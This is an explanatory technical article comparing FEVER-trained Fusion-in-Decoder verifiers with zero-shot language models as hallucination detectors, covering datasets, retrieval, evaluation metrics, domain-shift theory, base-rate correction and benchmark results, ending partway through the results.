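# Fine-tuned evidence-based classifiers and zero-shot language models as hallucination detectors

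## What a hallucination detector does and the two kinds compared

A hallucination detector checks whether a statement written by a language model is a hallucination, meaning that it is false or unsupported by the relevant evidence. One common type of detector is built around a verifier, a model that takes a statement, usually with some evidence, and scores how likely the statement is to be factual. The detector passes statements that score above a chosen threshold and flags the rest.

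Developers can fine-tune a verifier or prompt a general language model to act as one. In fine-tuning, the older method, they take claims that people have labelled, attach evidence to each, and adjust a pretrained model's weights until it reproduces the labels. The standard example is Fusion-in-Decoder, a design for combining many passages of text, trained on FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia. The newer method uses a zero-shot verifier, a general language model already trained to follow instructions, which needs no labelled claims from the target dataset. It receives the statement and the evidence in a prompt and answers whether the statement holds. A few-shot verifier works the same way but has a handful of labelled examples in its prompt.

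An example from *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* can illustrate both kinds of detector. Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) had several language models write short paragraphs about subjects from Wikipedia. One paragraph described the Institute for Employment Studies as "a government-linked think tank on British employment policy and practice". The closest Wikipedia passage describes a British centre for research and consultancy on employment and human resources, and mentions no link to government. The human annotators did not accept the sentence as factual.

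Both kinds of verifier receive the sentence and ten Wikipedia passages that a search tool has fetched for it. Fusion-in-Decoder pairs the sentence with each passage, encodes each pair separately, and outputs the kind of label it learned from FEVER. A zero-shot verifier takes all the passages in one prompt that ends with a yes-or-no question, and its score comes from the probabilities of the possible answers. Two zero-shot verifiers, ChatGPT and the largest model in Google's FLAN-T5 family, accepted the sentence. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain, it restated the passage and left out the government link.

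### Factuality and faithfulness

The sentence about the institute might be false, or it might be true but absent from the passages. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates these two problems. Factuality is agreement with the world, so a model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia fails it. Faithfulness is agreement with a given text, such as an article the model has to summarise. A model can be factual without being faithful. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may well be true, but the reference text does not contain it, so the paper counts it as an extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text. A model can also be faithful without being factual, as when it accurately summarises a mistaken article.

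A verifier trained for one standard, factuality or faithfulness, can often be used for the other because the computation is the same. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, write fact verification as a function D(y, E) of a claim y and evidence E. E is the function's only source of information about the world. If E consists of passages from a source that people trust, the output estimates factuality. If E is the article being summarized, the output estimates faithfulness. Guan and colleagues use their verifiers both ways, with Wikipedia passages for general claims and the original news article for summaries. They also word their prompts both ways, asking in one whether the given facts entail the statement and in another whether the statement is factually correct.

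When the evidence is incomplete, a detector may give a true statement a low score because it looks unsupported. A large language model also has knowledge stored in its weights, so it may approve a true statement that the document doesn't contain. This is an error if the task is to check faithfulness to the document, but not if the task is to check factuality.

Su and colleagues reserve the term "hallucination detection" for methods designed specifically for model output, most of which use signals from inside the generating model, such as its uncertainty over the next word. In their terms, Fusion-in-Decoder and the prompted language model are both fact verifiers, which work on any text, whether a person or a model wrote it. A company can therefore use them to check the output of a model whose internals it cannot inspect, and claims written by people can serve as training data for a detector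 of machine errors.

### FEVER

The largest early supply of such claims came from Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, whose title abbreviates "Fact Extraction and VERification". They sampled sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and gave them to trained annotators. Each annotator turned a sentence into short claims about a single fact, averaging 9.4 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then altered the claims in up to six ways. From "Barack Obama toured the UK", for instance, the guidelines derive:

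- a paraphrase, that he visited some places in the United Kingdom;
- a negation, that he had never been there;
- a similar substitute, that he visited France;
- a dissimilar substitute, that he attended the White House correspondents' dinner;
- a more specific claim, that he made a state visit to London;
- a more general claim, that he visited a country in the EU.

Some alterations keep a claim true, some make it false, and some make it impossible to check. Most annotators found it hard to write a negation that did more than insert "not", so the researchers redesigned the interface to discourage this. The wording of FEVER claims still reveals some of the labels.

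Annotators labeled the claims in a separate round of work, knowing which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They looked for sentences that supported or refuted it, and chose *Supported*, *Refuted* or *Not enough info*. For the first two labels they also recorded the deciding sentences, which later studies call gold evidence. Under the guidelines, they had to rely on the selected sentences and not on their own knowledge. "Shakira is Canadian" therefore gets *Not enough info* when the evidence describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is only one source among many. FEVER thus tests whether Wikipedia supports a claim, and it measures factuality to the extent that Wikipedia is right and complete.

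The labels are fairly good. On a sample of about 7,500 claims with five annotators each, the Fleiss kappa was 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers checked another 227 claims themselves and found 91.2 per cent correctly annotated. Most of the errors were in the choice of evidence, and only four labels were wrong.

The full set has 185,445 claims:

| Split | Supported | Refuted | Not enough info |
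|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 |
| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Test | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Reserved for a shared task | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 |

*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) gives different sizes for the evaluation sets, with 6,666 claims per class in both development and test. These sizes fit a later arrangement that combines the two small sets into one development set and uses the reserved claims as the test set. In the training data, 55 per cent of claims are *Supported*, while the evaluation sets are balanced across classes.

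Many later studies use a version with two labels. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, put eleven datasets into one format and tied them to a single copy of Wikipedia from August 2019. They dropped all *Not enough info* claims because they wanted every item to have an answer in that copy. They also added adversarial claims from a follow-up competition, and removed roughly a quarter of the development and test claims because their evidence no longer matched the newer pages. Their version has 104,966 training claims, 10,444 development claims and 10,100 test claims.

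Dropping the third label makes the task simpler but less like hallucination detection. The third label covers cases like the sentence about the institute, which are common in generated text. In the paragraphs that Guan and colleagues collected, annotators found no evidence either way for 25 to 31 per cent of the sentences, depending on the model that generated them. The researchers counted these sentences as non-factual, along with the false ones. A verifier fine-tuned on the two-label version is trained without such claims and can only give them one of two labels, neither of which fits.

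### Retrieval and Fusion-in-Decoder

Outside an annotated dataset, no one supplies the gold evidence, so a search tool, or retriever, has to find passages among millions. BM25, a widely used method from the 1990s, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It is fast and needs no training, but it can miss a passage that makes the same point in other words. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (Izacard, Caron and colleagues, 2021) introduced Contriever, which compares meanings instead. A neural network converts the query and every passage into vectors, then scores each passage by the dot product of its vector with the query's. The network learns without labels, by adjusting its weights so that two random excerpts from the same document score higher together than excerpts from different documents.

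The choice of retriever matters for verification. Guan and colleagues measured what share of the tokens in the gold evidence appeared in the top ten retrieved passages. On FEVER the figure was 88 per cent for BM25 and 95 per cent for Contriever. On BoolQ-FV, whose claims were rewritten from real search queries, it was 64 per cent for BM25 and 89 per cent for Contriever. FEVER claims are derived from Wikipedia sentences and keep much of their vocabulary, which probably explains why BM25's word matching does so well there. The error in a false claim can also mislead the search. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", where the sentence that refutes the claim is about Hawaii.

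The verifier has to combine the retrieved passages. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced a method for this called Fusion-in-Decoder, which was designed for answering questions. Adapting it to verification only requires replacing the question with a claim and the answer with a label. The method starts with a pretrained encoder-decoder model such as T5. The encoder turns input text into a series of vectors, one per token. The decoder then writes the output, and at each step it computes a weighted combination of those vectors, an operation called attention.

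For the sentence about the institute, the procedure runs as follows. The program joins the sentence to the first passage and its title in a fixed template, and the encoder processes this block alone. It does the same with the second passage and each of the others, always with the sentence repeated. The program then lays the ten encodings end to end, and the decoder attends to all of them together as it writes the label. As a formula, with s for the statement, p₁ to pₙ for the passages, E for the encoder and D for the decoder:

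label = D([E(s, p₁); E(s, p₂); … ; E(s, pₙ)])

Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the correct label. After training, the probability the model gives the "supported" label can serve as its factuality score. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out that the order of the passages makes no difference, because the encoder has no information about a passage's position in the list.

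The design can take in many passages because it encodes each one separately. Every token in an encoder's input interacts with every other token, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction* (2022) describes separate encoding as reducing the work from the square of the total length to the sum of the squares of the separate lengths. Izacard and Grave used 100 passages of up to 250 tokens. Encoding these separately requires 6.25 million pairwise interactions in each encoder layer, compared with 625 million for a single input of 25,000 tokens. With separate encoding, the work grows only in proportion to the number of passages. Going from 10 to 100 passages improved accuracy on two question-answering sets by 3.5 and 6 per cent.

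The drawback is that the encoder never compares one passage with another, so only the decoder can combine their evidence. For example, checking the FEVER claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA requires two pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives that county's population rank. About 17 per cent of FEVER claims need more than one sentence of evidence, and 12 per cent need more than one page.

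### Instruction tuning and zero-shot scoring

A zero-shot verifier gets its ability from a different kind of training, called instruction tuning. Without it, a language model continues text, and might respond to a request to check a claim by writing more requests. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a 137-billion-parameter model on a mixture of 62 datasets, including ones for translation, sentiment and question answering. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that phrase the task as an ordinary instruction. The resulting model, FLAN, did better than the original on types of task that were absent from the mixture. In the same experiments, however, instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks.

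To turn such a model into a verifier, Guan and colleagues write a prompt that contains the retrieved passages, the statement, and a question with the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". They could take the reply at face value, but that would yield only a verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and these probabilities allow a graded score:

p = P(yes words) / (P(yes words) + P(no words))

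The yes words are "A", "a", "Yes", "yes" and "YES", and the no words are the corresponding forms of "B" and "No". The program reads the probabilities where the first of these words appears in the reply. If none appears, it sets p to 0.5.

Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.52, "Yes" 0.10 and "yes" 0.02 for the sentence about the institute, a total of 0.64 for the yes words. It gives "B" 0.12 and "No" 0.04, a total of 0.16. The remaining 0.20 falls on words such as "The", which might open a longer reply. The score is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.80. These figures are invented, but the sentence passes at a threshold of 0.5, which matches the real outcome.

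The method sums over several spellings because a model can spread its probability over many ways of saying the same thing, a problem Wei and colleagues describe. Counting only the exact words "Yes" and "No" would give a score of 0.10 / 0.14, or 0.71, in this example. The method also needs access to the probabilities. GPT-3.5's interface returned them for only the top five candidates and ChatGPT's returned none, so Guan and colleagues had to score ChatGPT's answers as 1 or 0.

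A model is called "zero-shot" if it receives no labelled examples for the target dataset, whatever its earlier training included. Wei and colleagues distinguish two definitions of an unseen task. The looser one requires only that the particular dataset be absent from training. The stricter one, which they adopt, requires that every dataset of the same type be absent. Before testing FLAN on whether one sentence follows from another, they removed all datasets for that task from its training, along with the paraphrase datasets. FLAN-T5, which was trained on more than 1,800 tasks, meets the looser definition on FEVER but not the stricter one. Its training mixture did not include FEVER, according to Guan and colleagues, but it did include SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence and labels. ChatGPT's training data are not public, so outsiders cannot check it against either definition.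 Labels can also influence a zero-shot result if someone tries several prompts on labelled examples and keeps the best.

The two kinds of verifier therefore differ only in degree. In the comparison by Guan and colleagues, even the Fusion-in-Decoder model started as a FLAN-T5 model with 780 million parameters and was then fine-tuned on FEVER. That last stage of training, on a single source of claims, separates it from a zero-shot verifier.

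### How to measure a verifier

Both kinds of verifier produce a score between 0 and 1, so the same measures apply to both. The table shows ten statements invented for illustration, with "factual" as the positive class and a threshold of 0.5. Statement D is the sentence about the institute.

| Statement | Score | True label | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | factual | passed, correct |
| B | 0.94 | factual | passed, correct |
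| C | 0.88 | factual | passed, correct |
| D | 0.80 | non-factual | missed hallucination |
| E | 0.74 | factual | passed, correct |
| F | 0.66 | non-factual | missed hallucination |
| G | 0.55 | factual | passed, correct |
| H | 0.35 | factual | false alarm |
| I | 0.25 | non-factual | flagged, correct |
| J | 0.10 | non-factual | flagged, correct |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here 7 out of 10. A useless verifier can have high accuracy when most statements belong to one class. In SummEval, one of the sets of news summaries that Guan and colleagues use, 719 of 798 statements are factual, so a program that passes every statement is 90 per cent accurate. The base rate, which is the share of non-factual statements in a stream, is 10 per cent in SummEval and 40 per cent in the table.

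Precision is the share of passed statements that are factual, which is 5 of 7 (0.71) in the table. Recall is the share of factual statements that pass, which is 5 of 6 (0.83). With "factual" as the positive class, high recall means few false alarms, but the detector can still miss hallucinations. In the table, it catches only 2 of 4. Some studies make "non-factual" the positive class, so their recall is the share of hallucinations caught.

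F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. For the factual class it is 0.77. For the non-factual class, where precision is 2 of 3 and recall is 2 of 4, it is 0.57. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.67, and gives both classes equal weight however rare one of them is. A program that labeled all ten statements factual would have an accuracy of 0.60 but a macro-F1 of 0.38.

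All these figures depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.82, the detector in the table would pass only A, B and C. It would catch every hallucination but raise three false alarms, and its accuracy would still be 0.70. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a single threshold. It equals the chance that a random factual statement scores above a random non-factual one. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs, and the factual statement scores higher in 19, so AUROC is 0.79. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

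A detector can rank statements well and still give them misleading scores. Its scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80 per cent of the statements scoring about 0.8 are factual. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), we sort the statements into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of factual statements, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of statements in its bin. Guan and colleagues use 20 bins, but five are enough for our ten statements. The top bin, from 0.8 upwards, holds A to D, which have an average score of 0.90 and a factual share of 0.75, a gap of 0.15. The other bins, from highest to lowest, hold two, one, two and one statements, with gaps of 0.20, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10. The weighted average gives an ECE of 0.195.

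A verifier can have a low ECE without being useful. Guan and colleagues note that a model that always answers 0.5 on a balanced set has an ECE of zero but cannot tell true claims from false ones. ECE and AUROC also penalise verifiers that return only a verdict. When the researchers rounded FLAN-T5's scores on FEVER to 0 or 1, its ECE doubled from 3.1 to 6.2 per cent and its AUROC fell from 98.2 to 93.9 per cent, though its verdicts had not changed. ChatGPT's ECE and AUROC are penalised in the same way, so its accuracy is the fairer basis for comparison.

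## Theory of why accuracy falls on new data

The measures above describe a verifier's performance on one set of statements, and a verifier that judges 95 per cent of FEVER claims correctly may do much worse on a chatbot's answers. Each set of data has a joint distribution P(x, y), where x is a statement with its evidence and y is its label, factual or non-factual. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in this distribution. The inputs, the base rate or the meaning of the label can change.

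### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but P(y | x), the chance that a given statement with given evidence is factual, stays the same. FEVER's short claims contain one fact each, whereas a sentence from a model's paragraph may contain several. It may also begin with "He" or "The company", so that its subject is clear only from the sentence before. A perfect verifier would cope with the change, but *Shift Happens* points out that any other classifier may do worse. For example, a verifier may have learned to associate the word "not" with refuted FEVER claims, a shortcut that may fail on ordinary prose.

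Prior probability shift, or label shift, is a change in the base rate, P(y), while P(x | y), the mix of statements within each class, stays the same. In FEVER's training data, 72.9 per cent of the claims with a definite verdict are supported. In the model-written paragraphs that Guan and colleagues collected, annotators judged 27.3 per cent of the sentences factual (155 of 568). The base rate also varies within FEVER, since 51.7 per cent of the claims in Guan and colleagues' FEVER test sample are factual (517 of 1,000).

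Concept shift is a change in what the label means, so the same statement with the same evidence gets a different label. FEVER labels the claim that Shakira is Canadian *Not enough info*, but it would be non-factual under the two-way labels of Guan and colleagues. Petroni and colleagues also count "not enough information" as false when one of their baseline systems outputs it.

Moving from FEVER to paragraphs written by a model makes all three changes at once, so a fall in accuracy alone does not show which of them caused it.

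### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when the data change. They call the original data the source and the new data the target. For any classifier h in a class H, such as all the verifiers that one network could become with different weights, they show that

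ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the target error, the share of target statements that h labels wrongly, and ε_S(h) is the same share for source statements. A further term accounts for the error in estimating d from a limited number of statements, and it shrinks as the samples grow.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the source and target inputs are, using the classifiers in H. Two of these classifiers may disagree at different rates on source and target data, and half the divergence is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers. Computing it requires statements from both domains but no labels.

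The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint classifier, meaning the lowest sum of source error and target error that any classifier in H achieves. It is small if one set of weights could do well on both source and target. For example, two datasets might contain the same inputs but give opposite labels to a fifth of them, because one tests factuality and the other faithfulness. Any classifier would then be wrong about each of those inputs in one dataset or the other, so λ would be at least 0.2.

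The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the best joint classifier.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Its error is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus ½ d(S, T), by the definition of the divergence.
3. The two can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

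Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* forming λ.

Under the bound, a low source error does not guarantee a low target error, but the bound is too loose to predict the size of the gap. The divergence uses the worst pair of classifiers in H, which may behave very differently from h and h*. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Suppose this classifier misclassifies 5 per cent of FEVER claims as model prose and 5 per cent of model sentences as FEVER claims. The estimated divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 1.8, and half of it is 0.9. For a verifier with a source error of 0.05, the bound is then 0.95 plus λ. Almost any verifier would satisfy this bound, so the true gap could be large or close to zero.

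Calculating λ also requires labelled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues note that someone with enough of it would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, they assumed that λ was negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for all products. That assumption is less safe for fact-checking datasets, whose label definitions differ.

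In those experiments the bound was more useful for comparisons than for absolute numbers. For two of the source domains, books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, but more distant domains still produced higher errors. With values close to those in the review experiments, it is better under the theory to ignore the source data entirely once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples. That figure applies to a simple linear classifier with 1,600 word features, and it could be very different for a large neural verifier.

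### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, a simple formula can correct the scores. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' theorem. For two classes it is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that a statement is factual divided by the probability that it is not:

P(factual | x) / P(non-factual | x) = [P(x | factual) / P(x | non-factual)] × [P(factual) / P(non-factual)]

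The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, compares how common x is among factual and non-factual statements. The second factor is the class odds, which depend only on the base rate. Under pure label shift the likelihood ratio stays the same, so

new odds = old odds × (new class odds / old class odds)

A verifier trained on FEVER's supported and refuted claims might give a sentence from a model's paragraph a score of 0.80. The odds that a claim is supported are 80,035 / 29,775 = 2.69 in the training data, and the odds that a sentence is factual are 155 / 413 = 0.375 in the new data, so the ratio of new to old odds is 0.140. The score of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4, and multiplying by the ratio gives 4 × 0.140 = 0.56. The corrected score is 0.56 / 1.56 = 0.36, which means the sentence is probably not factual.

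The correction can instead go into the threshold. For a sentence to have an even chance of being factual in the new data, its old odds must be 1 / 0.140, or about 7.2, which corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.88. A threshold of 0.5 must therefore rise to 0.88 to have the same meaning. (Where to set it in practice also depends on the cost of each kind of error.)

The right correction depends on which model wrote the text and for what task. The table applies the formula to the shares of factual sentences that Guan and colleagues found when models completed a sentence from its first two tokens and when they wrote a paragraph.

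| Source of the sentences | Share factual | A score of 0.80 becomes | A threshold of 0.50 becomes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, completed sentences | 89.8% | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| FLAN-T5, completed sentences | 33.3% | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5, paragraphs | 37.4% | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| All four models, paragraphs | 27.3% | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| FLAN-T5, paragraphs | 10.2% | 0.14 | 0.96 |

Very confident scores change much less. With the ratio of 0.140, a score of 0.99 falls only to 0.93. The correction also preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot change AUROC. Pure label shift cannot change AUROC either, because AUROC compares factual statements with non-factual ones regardless of how many there are of each. If a verifier's AUROC falls on new data by more than chance would explain, something other than the base rate has changed.

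Precision changes with the share of statements that are factual. If a detector passes 90 per cent of factual statements and 10 per cent of non-factual ones, 4 per cent of the statements it passes would be hallucinations when 73 per cent of all statements are factual. That would rise to 23 per cent when only 27 per cent are factual.

The new base rate is often unknown, but Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. They start with the training base rate, correct every score, take the average corrected score as a new estimate of the share of factual statements, and repeat until the estimate settles. They tested this on artificial data with a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up 10 per cent of the test data, the procedure estimated 14.7 per cent and raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent. Using the true share would have given 94.0 per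 cent. The method's main assumption is that only the class proportions change, and the researchers built the test sets to meet it.

The formula also assumes that the original scores are calibrated. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even an ideal classifier, perfectly calibrated on the source data, needs correcting when the base rate changes. Neural networks are often miscalibrated to begin with, so Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, first calibrate the scores on held-out source data and then apply the procedure of Saerens and colleagues. On several image datasets, this did better than two methods that retrain the classifier.

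Correcting for the base rate may not be enough to calibrate a detector's scores. The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every statement, so it cannot fix scores that are all too extreme. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) reports this problem with an image classifier, whose log-probabilities had to be rescaled as well as shifted.

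The assumption most likely to fail in fact-checking is that each class looks the same in the training data and the new data. It is reasonable in Alexandari and colleagues' medical example, where an outbreak increases the number of patients but does not change the symptoms. False statements differ more depending on their source. A false FEVER claim often contains one obvious substitution, while a language model may add a plausible detail that no passage mentions.

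The corrected score of 0.36 in the worked example is right only if the likelihood ratio carries over to model prose unchanged. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4, and dividing by the class odds of 2.69 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so the statement is only slightly more typical of factual claims than of non-factual ones. The correct score would be 0.27 if such statements were equally common in both classes of model prose, and 0.53 if they were three times as common in the factual class.

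### Why zero-shot verifiers are not exempt

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) identifies sensitivity to distribution shift as a weakness of detectors that need a separately trained classifier. A zero-shot verifier's weights are not fitted to a single dataset such as FEVER, so it has less opportunity to learn that dataset's shortcuts. But the bound of Ben-David and colleagues holds for every classifier in H, regardless of how it was developed, so a prompted model's good result on FEVER doesn't guarantee a good result on other data either.

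Zero-shot verifiers also have an implicit base rate, a tendency towards "yes" or "no" when the evidence is inconclusive. The precision and recall that Guan and colleagues report for the model-written paragraphs imply that GPT-3.5 accepted about 68 per cent of the sentences as factual, although only 27 per cent were. FLAN-T5 accepted about 26 per cent. The two ranked the sentences almost equally well, with AUROCs of 87.7 and 88.0 per cent, so they differ mainly in their tendency to answer "yes". The base-rate formula is hard to apply here because it requires the old class odds, and a general language model has no training split for the task from which to calculate them. A developer would have to estimate the tendency from labelled statements.

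The tendency can change with the wording of the prompt. Guan and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt and measured the correlation between the scores and the human labels, where 100 is perfect agreement. On sentences from the paragraphs, FLAN-T5 averaged 65.6 with a standard deviation of 1.7 across the prompts, and GPT-3.5 averaged 44.0 with a standard deviation of 5.7. Adding five labelled examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's average to 52.9 but lowered FLAN-T5's to 60.0.

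Changes in the inputs affect these models too. ChatGPT's AUROC was 84.1 per cent on sentences that made sense alone but 75.1 per cent on those that referred to something earlier in the paragraph, even when the prompt included the context.

A prompt also leaves the meaning of "supported" open. A model may accept a claim because the evidence makes it likely, whereas FEVER's annotators would have required more explicit evidence. In the paragraphs, FLAN-T5 had an AUROC of 90.2 per cent when separating factual sentences from false ones, but only 84.7 per cent when separating them from sentences without evidence. For ChatGPT, the figures were 82.8 and 75.0 per cent. The completed sentences did not show this drop, though only 21 of them lacked evidence.

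### When detection is possible at all

The bound and the correction both concern classifiers that learn from two classes. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a detector that learns from true statements alone. They assume a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements true in it. One world is real, but the detector is not told which. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a statement is true in any given world on the list and whether the language model would produce it. After each example, it guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct.

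Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed if and only if a learner could identify the real world from the same examples. If the real world can be identified, the detector can check the model's statements against it one by one. Conversely, given a working detector, a learner can first discard every candidate world that lacks a statement it has seen. Worlds that contain all the true statements and some false ones survive this test. The learner then runs the detector on each remaining world as if it were a language model's output, and the detector eventually identifies those that contain falsehoods.

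Identification from true examples is impossible for most collections of worlds. For a simple case, number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n only the first n statements are true, and in one further world they all are. The language model produces every statement. Suppose that after seeing statements 1 to 50 the detector decides that the model does not hallucinate. The same examples fit world 50, where it does, so an adversary can repeat them until the detector changes its answer. The adversary then continues with statement 51 and waits for the detector to change back. If this goes on forever, every statement appears, so all of them are true, but the detector never settles. (The paper's own example, in which each world consists of the multiples of one number, does not in fact show the difficulty, because the smallest number to appear eventually identifies the world. The theorem does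 not depend on it.)

Labelled errors make detection possible. In the second version of the problem, every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, true or false, so the detector only has to check whether the model produces any statement labelled false. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually appear with that label. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that labelled errors are essential, and cite this as theoretical support for training with human feedback.

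FEVER's refuted claims are labelled errors of this kind, but the theorem does not show that they are enough for other domains. The theorem's detector looks statements up and never has to judge an unlabelled one, whereas a real verifier has to generalise from a limited set. The theorem gives no reason to prefer fine-tuned verifiers to prompted ones either, since developers also train general language models on human feedback about bad answers.

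The setting also differs from practice in that the detector gives one verdict on the whole model, while a safety check needs a verdict on each statement. There are no prompts or retrieved passages, the labels contain no mistakes, and time and computation are unlimited. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications make the negative result stronger, because real conditions are harder. But their standard of success is also very strict. A single false statement counts as hallucination, and the detector must eventually stop making mistakes, so one that caught 95 per cent of hallucinations would fail even though it would still be useful.

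They leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs, whether it can work despite wrong labels, and whether it could at least detect when the hallucination rate exceeds some limit. Research on the related problem of identification has made more progress with imperfect data. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) describes several earlier models in which the stream of examples contains false statements or omits true ones, including one that allows infinitely many errors but limits their density.

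## The direct comparison of Fusion-in-Decoder with zero-shot models

Guan and colleagues measured how much accuracy a verifier trained on FEVER loses on other data, and whether a zero-shot verifier loses less. The theory does not predict either result. They gave both kinds of verifier the same statements and searched the same copy of Wikipedia for evidence. Their zero-shot verifiers date from 2022 and early 2023 and are much weaker than current models, so the results are better evidence about the effects of fine-tuning on a single dataset than about what prompting can achieve today.

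### Verifiers and test sets

Guan and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier was Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), built on the 780-million-parameter FLAN-T5. They trained a separate copy on each of three sets of claims about Wikipedia: FEVER, BoolQ-FV and FM2. The zero-shot verifiers were the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Each verifier received ten passages that Contriever had retrieved.

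*Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) introduces BoolQ-FV, a dataset of claims made from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Crowdworkers reworded each question as a claim, keeping as many of its words as possible, so "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." Annotators then looked for evidence in whole Wikipedia articles, whereas FEVER uses only the introductions. They agreed less often than FEVER's annotators (a Fleiss kappa of 0.36, compared with 0.68). Many of the questions leave out a condition that decides the answer. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the UK but false in the USA. For 15 per cent of the claims, one section of the article supports the claim and another refutes it.

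Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues designed the online game behind FM2 to produce difficult claims (*Fool Me Twice*, 2021). One player writes a true or false claim based on a Wikipedia page. Another player sees two such claims and must pick the false one within a time limit, and can spend points to see evidence. If the second player is right, the points spent go to the writer, so the writer's best strategy is to write claims that people can settle only with the evidence.

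The test samples contain 1,000 claims from FEVER, 613 from BoolQ-FV and 1,380 from FM2. Guan and colleagues removed claims without gold evidence, so each remaining claim is either supported or refuted.

### Results on Wikipedia claims

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with AUROC in brackets. Each FiD score comes from the copy trained on the dataset it is tested on, so the FiD results are in-domain.

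| Verifier | FEVER | BoolQ-FV | FM2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FiD, 780M, fine-tuned | 94.6 (98.2) | 82.7 (88.5) | 77.0 (85.6) |
| FLAN-T5, 11B, zero-shot | 93.8 (98.2) | 85.5 (94.7) | 82.0 (89.5) |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 91.7 (96.6) | 81.7 (87.4) | 77.5 (82.8) |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 92.8 (92.6) | 87.3 (88.0) | 79.1 (78.6) |
| Always "factual" | 51.7 (50.0) | 70.6 (50.0) | 49.4 (50.0) |

On FEVER, FiD classified 946 claims correctly and FLAN-T5 classified 938, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their ECEs were also close, at 2.9 and 3.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on about 100,000 labelled claims thus made FiD about as accurate and well calibrated as a general model fourteen times its size.

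FLAN-T5 did better than FiD on the other two sets, even though FiD had been trained on claims from the same source. Its 5.0-point lead on FM2 is more than three times the standard error. On BoolQ-FV, its 2.8-point lead in accuracy could be due to chance, but its 6.2-point lead in AUROC is about four standard errors.

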